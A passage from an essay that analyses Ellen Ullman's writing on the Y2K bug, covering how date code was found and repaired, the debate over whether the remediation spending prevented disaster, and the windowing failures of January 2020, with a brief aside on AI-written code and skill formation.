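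Ullman's argument therefore better supports the claim that knowledge of old systems is expensive to recover than the claim that it is lost. She writes that people can use old systems "or throw away, with little choice in between". The FAA did have a choice in between, which by its own estimate cost about an eightieth as much as an interim replacement. But it also had a fixed deadline, and if its search for scattered knowledge had taken two years longer, the results would have come too late to use.

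### Machine learning and code written by AI

In 2017 Ullman told Knowledge at Wharton that machine learning produces programs whose original writers "may not know what is happening anymore". This problem differs from forgetting. Programmers write a training procedure that adjusts a model's many internal numbers until its outputs improve, but nobody ever wrote out how the finished numbers produce an answer. Researchers have to find out by experiment because no retired programmer could tell them.

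Code written by AI is closer to the code Ullman's wizards generate, because people can read it but may not bother. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library, some with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI users averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The study was small and tested people minutes after the task, so it can't show what happens over years of work.

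AI can also help people understand old code. Diggs and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Legacy Code Modernization*, had language models write comments for programs in MUMPS, an old language common in hospitals, and in mainframe assembly language. The comments were mostly accurate and useful, though assembly language caused more difficulty. Newer models should do better, but if nobody recorded the reason for a rule, a model can only guess.

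## What the repairs and the rollover showed about control

In "The Myth of Order", Ullman says that programmers can't find every fault in a large system, so engineers have to assume it will sometimes fail. So they keep backups, write down ways around known faults, and arrange for someone to come in at night.

Ullman is right that testing can't find everything. A program that makes 30 independent yes-or-no decisions can take 2³⁰ paths, about a billion, and a tester who tried a thousand a second would need twelve days to cover them. With 60 decisions, the same tester would need more than 36 million years. Programmers can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, which covers every path at once. But neither a proof nor a test against the design would have caught the two-digit year, because it was part of the design.

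The article's subheading goes much further and describes software as "out of control", like a natural system. Ullman may not have written it. Magazine editors usually write subheadings, and Wired's founding executive editor, Kevin Kelly, had published *Out of Control*, a book about machines and living things, in 1994. In the online discussion *Ellen Ullman, Life in Code* (Lebkowsky and Ullman, 2017), Ullman recalls that Wired edited the article so heavily that she asked the magazine to remove her name.

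The article supports a narrower claim, that nobody can guarantee a large system is free of faults. Most of the people in it are bringing one particular fault under control. They can stop a program, change it and restart it, which nobody can do with the weather. A pilot has this ordinary kind of control over an aircraft but can't promise that no part will fail.

In a 2017 discussion, Ullman wrote that the problems behind Y2K were "still operating, even more than ever", and that people were losing agency to the algorithms behind social media, medical decisions and stock markets. But the same year she told Knowledge at Wharton that she wanted the public to know that code is "written by people and can be changed by people". She seems to think that people have lost control but could get some of it back.

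### Danny Hillis and the missed wake-up calls

The computer designer Danny Hillis had already treated control and danger as separate questions. In *The myth of Y2K*, a Newsweek column, Hillis (1998) predicted that thousands of hotel guests would miss their wake-up calls and that dog licences would fail to expire. He expected little worse, because people could inspect a mainframe's cheques before posting them, and most of the small controllers built into equipment did not keep track of the time.

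Hillis also explains how a frightening story could spread without much evidence. In his example, an expert knows that some industrial machines track their own maintenance and speculates that elevators might do the same. An elevator whose records showed a hundred years of missed maintenance would probably sit on the ground floor, but a plunging elevator makes a better story. When a fact checker calls the manufacturer, the company says "no comment" because it fears a lawsuit.

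Yet Hillis thought the rumour lasted because it was partly true, in that nobody understands how all the technology works. "We are no longer in complete command of our creations," he writes, and he expects people to influence their technology but never again to control it. So he feared Y2K less than Ullman did but made a stronger claim about the loss of control.

Hillis's own example is a mechanic who told him that his car needed a new "Module". Hillis asked what the module did, and the mechanic said, "It breaks." Hillis tells this as a story about ignorance, but the mechanic had a device that identified the part, and he could get another one. That gave him limited control for as long as somebody kept making modules. The FAA had trouble with the Host when spares ran low. People who each know part of a system can keep it running if they can still reach one another.

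### Finding and changing the dates

Remediation was the work of finding, changing and testing date code. In her 2017 chapter, Ullman follows a man at the Federal Reserve whom she calls Jim Fuller. He began with an inventory, since he couldn't repair programs he didn't know he had. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that many firms and public agencies found at this stage that their inventories were inaccurate or that they had none.

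Fuller then scanned the code for dates. A scanning program can search for names such as YEAR, but it can easily miss a date that a programmer called X7, so people still had to read the code and test it. The Federal Reserve had only the binary for some programs. Fuller's team converted this into assembler, a notation with roughly one readable line for each machine instruction. Assembler shows what a program does step by step, but it lacks the original comments and usually the original names. Ullman told Knowledge at Wharton that working on 1960s machine code with no backup was "really a chore".

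A railroad in the same chapter avoided most of this work by setting its clocks to 1972. Both 1972 and 2000 are leap years that begin on a Saturday, so every date falls on the same day of the week. The weekdays keep matching in later years because 28 years, including seven leap days, is exactly 1,461 weeks. But a clock set back 28 years will reach the end of 1999 again on 31 December 2027, and any program still relying on it will then have the original problem.

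When the oil company Texaco tested a pipeline meter for 2000, the year appeared as ":0". The meter probably counted years from 1900 and converted the count into text one digit at a time. In ASCII, the standard numbering of characters, the digits 0 to 9 have the codes 48 to 57, so a program can turn a digit into text by adding 48. Counting from 1900, 2000 is year 100, which is ten tens and no ones. Adding 48 to 10 gives 58, the code for a colon.

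| Year | Count from 1900 | Tens | Units | Text displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 99 | 9 | 9 | 99 |
| 2000 | 100 | 10 | 0 | :0 |
| 2001 | 101 | 10 | 1 | :1 |
| 2010 | 110 | 11 | 0 | ;0 |

If this is right, the meter held the correct year and only displayed it wrongly. A person reading the screen could have worked out the error, but another program expecting two digits might have rejected the reading. A search for stored two-digit years could have missed the fault, since the meter didn't store one. This is good evidence for Ullman's view that faults escape a careful search, and for the value of testing.

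### Why the engineers feared everyone else's systems

Fuller and Jay Abshier of Texaco both trusted their own systems, which they had tested, and worried about everyone else's. For the electricity supply, the telephone network and their suppliers' computers, they mostly had to rely on what other people told them, and concern about legal liability could make those people guarded. Congress tried to help in October 1998 with a law that limited the liability of companies that shared year-2000 information in good faith.

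Hillis had noticed the same pattern among experts. He writes that the responsible ones knew their own systems were likely to cause inconvenience rather than disaster, but they needed money to prevent even that. They kept quiet about other people's systems, he adds, because they didn't know. If most of them were right about their own systems, most of their fears about everyone else's were mistaken.

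The worry was still reasonable for a company with many suppliers. If it has 500, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being ready, the chance that all are ready is less than 1 percent. On average, five won't be ready. That might not matter much, since a company can often wait for a delivery or buy elsewhere, but it can't easily replace its electricity supplier. By late 1999 the important industries were checking each other. Banks assessed the telephone companies, which assessed the power companies, and published what they found.

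### What happened on 1 January 2000

By the time the Senate committee published its final report on 29 February 2000, it had heard of hundreds of computer problems since New Year. Most had been quickly corrected, and none had caused serious disruption. Problems in the United States included delayed Medicare payments, double charges on some credit cards, trouble with emergency telephone lines in several places, and a partial loss of service from a spy satellite system. Abroad, the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage and a nuclear power plant had problems that didn't affect safety.

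The committee thought nobody would ever know the full number of faults, because companies and governments had no reason to report one they could quietly fix. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the official international centre, although reliable news services had described many there. In a speech that day, covered in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said there had been more problems overseas than the press had reported, because people were embarrassed. He may have been right, although a power cut would have been harder to hide than a billing error.

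The United States had spent about $100 billion, of which the federal government spent about $8.5 billion. Other estimates for the country ranged from $134 billion to $225 billion. For the whole world, one research firm estimated $320 billion and a Newsweek journalist estimated $500 billion.

One of the main fears had faded before the rollover. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips, the small processors built into equipment, would fail. Analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001 percent, or ten chips in a million instead of 20,000 to 30,000. Repairs to office software can't explain a difference that large. The likely reason, which Hillis gave in 1998, is that most of these chips don't depend on the date.

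### Whether the work prevented a disaster

Ullman believes the danger was real and that programmers averted it. She watched the new year arrive around the world on a muted television, and nothing major happened. She told Knowledge at Wharton that there were small, local failures and that she wished they had been better publicised, because then people would know that Y2K "wasn't a hoax". The Star Tribune's *20 years ago today, Y2K came and went harmlessly* takes a similar view and gives most of the credit for the quick repairs to programmers who were watching sensitive systems that night.

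Successful prevention is hard to tell apart from a false alarm. In Edge's *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (2000), the economist W. Brian Arthur imagines a German town in the year 1000 that pays "rat preventers" heavily and then complains that there were no rats. The complaint would be fair if a neighboring town had hired nobody and also had no rats.

The Australian economist Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money spent on year-2000 repairs was wasted, and that most organisations should have waited for faults to appear and then fixed them. Italy's official year-2000 body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. The country confined its repairs to critical systems, and many experts thought even those repairs inadequate. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy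 and Germany around the new year. Not much went wrong in Italy, or in the many small businesses and schools that had done little to prepare.

The Senate committee was also surprised by the results abroad, and gave several explanations. It had known little about how much other countries depended on computers. Many of them did more work in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, using American tools and experience. Multinational companies had pushed their host countries to prepare, and some organisations switched to manual methods or had extra staff standing by.

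Quiggin accepts that very poor countries had fewer computers to go wrong, but he finds that explanation absurd for Italy. He also says that if the job required checking huge numbers of individual devices, Italy couldn't have used other countries' results. This is a good objection for devices but a weaker one for commercial software, which a vendor can repair once and send to all its customers.

Quiggin is less convincing when he argues that the answer was clear by mid-1999. Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would come during 1999, so he expected about twice as many in 2000. No critical system had failed in 1999, so his method predicted no critical failures in 2000. But if critical failures were independent and the true rate was two a year, a year with none would still happen about 14 percent of the time, and doubling the true rate would give four expected failures in 2000.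 The clean record of 1999 also came after years of repairs, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened without them.

A White House council reported that over 70 percent of surveyed companies had experienced year-2000 glitches before the rollover, and that the public noticed almost none of them. This supports Ullman, because the faults were real and common, but also Quiggin, because companies evidently could fix most of them as they appeared.

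Quiggin makes an exception for a few critical systems that have to run continuously, which would surely include the ones that move money between banks. So he and Ullman disagree mainly about how many systems were critical. Waiting for a failure does little harm when somebody can repair it within hours, but the knowledge needed for a repair had sometimes been lost, as Ullman describes. Fuller's programmers had to reconstruct some programs from binary before they could change them, and a bank can't wait for that with its payments stopped.

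Some people also made money from the repairs. Malicious Life's *The Y2K Bug Part 2* quotes Hillis saying that they did much to drive the rewriting. Quiggin thinks they only amplified an existing fear, and that incentives inside organisations mattered more. Managers who advised waiting would get little credit for the savings and all the blame for a failure, whereas those who repaired everything could claim success if nothing happened.

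Some of the spending had benefits beyond the date repairs. The Senate committee found that many organisations had documented their old systems for the first time, which reversed a little of the loss that Ullman describes. *Lesson in Successful Disaster Planning* (Schneier, 2014) says that the Federal Reserve seems to have used its year-2000 preparations after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that they worked. The systems' owners could have had these benefits without fixing every date.

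The best evidence would come from comparing similar organisations that prepared to different degrees, but hardly anybody did that research. Quiggin observes in *Y2K* that, twenty-five years later, almost no one has changed their mind. Judging from the available evidence, repairing critical financial systems was sensible, and checking everything that contained a chip was mostly a waste. Nobody has shown at what point between those two the spending stopped being worthwhile.

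### Windowing and the failures of January 2020

Many repairs were never meant to be permanent. Windowing was cheaper than widening every stored year to four digits. The program keeps its two-digit years and uses a cut-off to decide which century each belongs to. With a cut-off of 20, the rule is:

- if the stored year is less than 20, add 2000, so 19 means 2019
- otherwise, add 1900, so 20 means 1920

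This works until the end of 2019, and then the program jumps back a century. It can fail earlier if it handles future dates, so a program that issues cards valid for five years would have had trouble in 2015. This method also misreads a 1915 birth date as 2015. A programmer can avoid the jump by having the program calculate its cut-off from the current date, so the window moves forward every year, but a fixed number is simpler.

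Programs also use different cut-offs. The *Y2K Glossary* gives the example of a program that reads 00 to 50 as years in the 2000s. If a program with a cut-off of 20 sends it the year 1930 as "30", it will read the year as 2030. Each program follows its own rule correctly, so testing either one alone won't reveal the problem. The Senate committee's final report warned about this problem and about what would happen as each "pivot year" approached.

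In January 2020 card payments failed at parking meters in New York, some cash registers in Poland stopped printing receipts, and the wrestling game WWE 2K20 wouldn't start. New Scientist blamed windowing. Joho the Blog's *Y2K’s 1% solution* cites the magazine's estimate that about 80 percent of year-2000 repairs used this method. The failures in 2020 were few and mostly minor, so most of those repairs must have had a later cut-off, or the owners must have replaced or fixed the systems by then.

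Not all of these failures came from old repairs. The supplier of New York's meters blamed an expiry date in its payment software. WWE 2K20 had come out only the previous October, and players got it running by setting their consoles' clocks back to 2019, much as the railroad had done with 1972. The software company Splunk, founded in 2003, had to warn customers that its product recognised two-digit years only up to 19, a limit its programmers had written after the year-2000 repairs.

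Ullman had warned in the Wired article that renovated systems might need renovating again. She was right, although the damage was small and the Senate committee's warning was more precise. The programmers who chose 20 as a cut-off knew what had gone wrong with the two-digit year, but they still counted on nobody running their code twenty years later.
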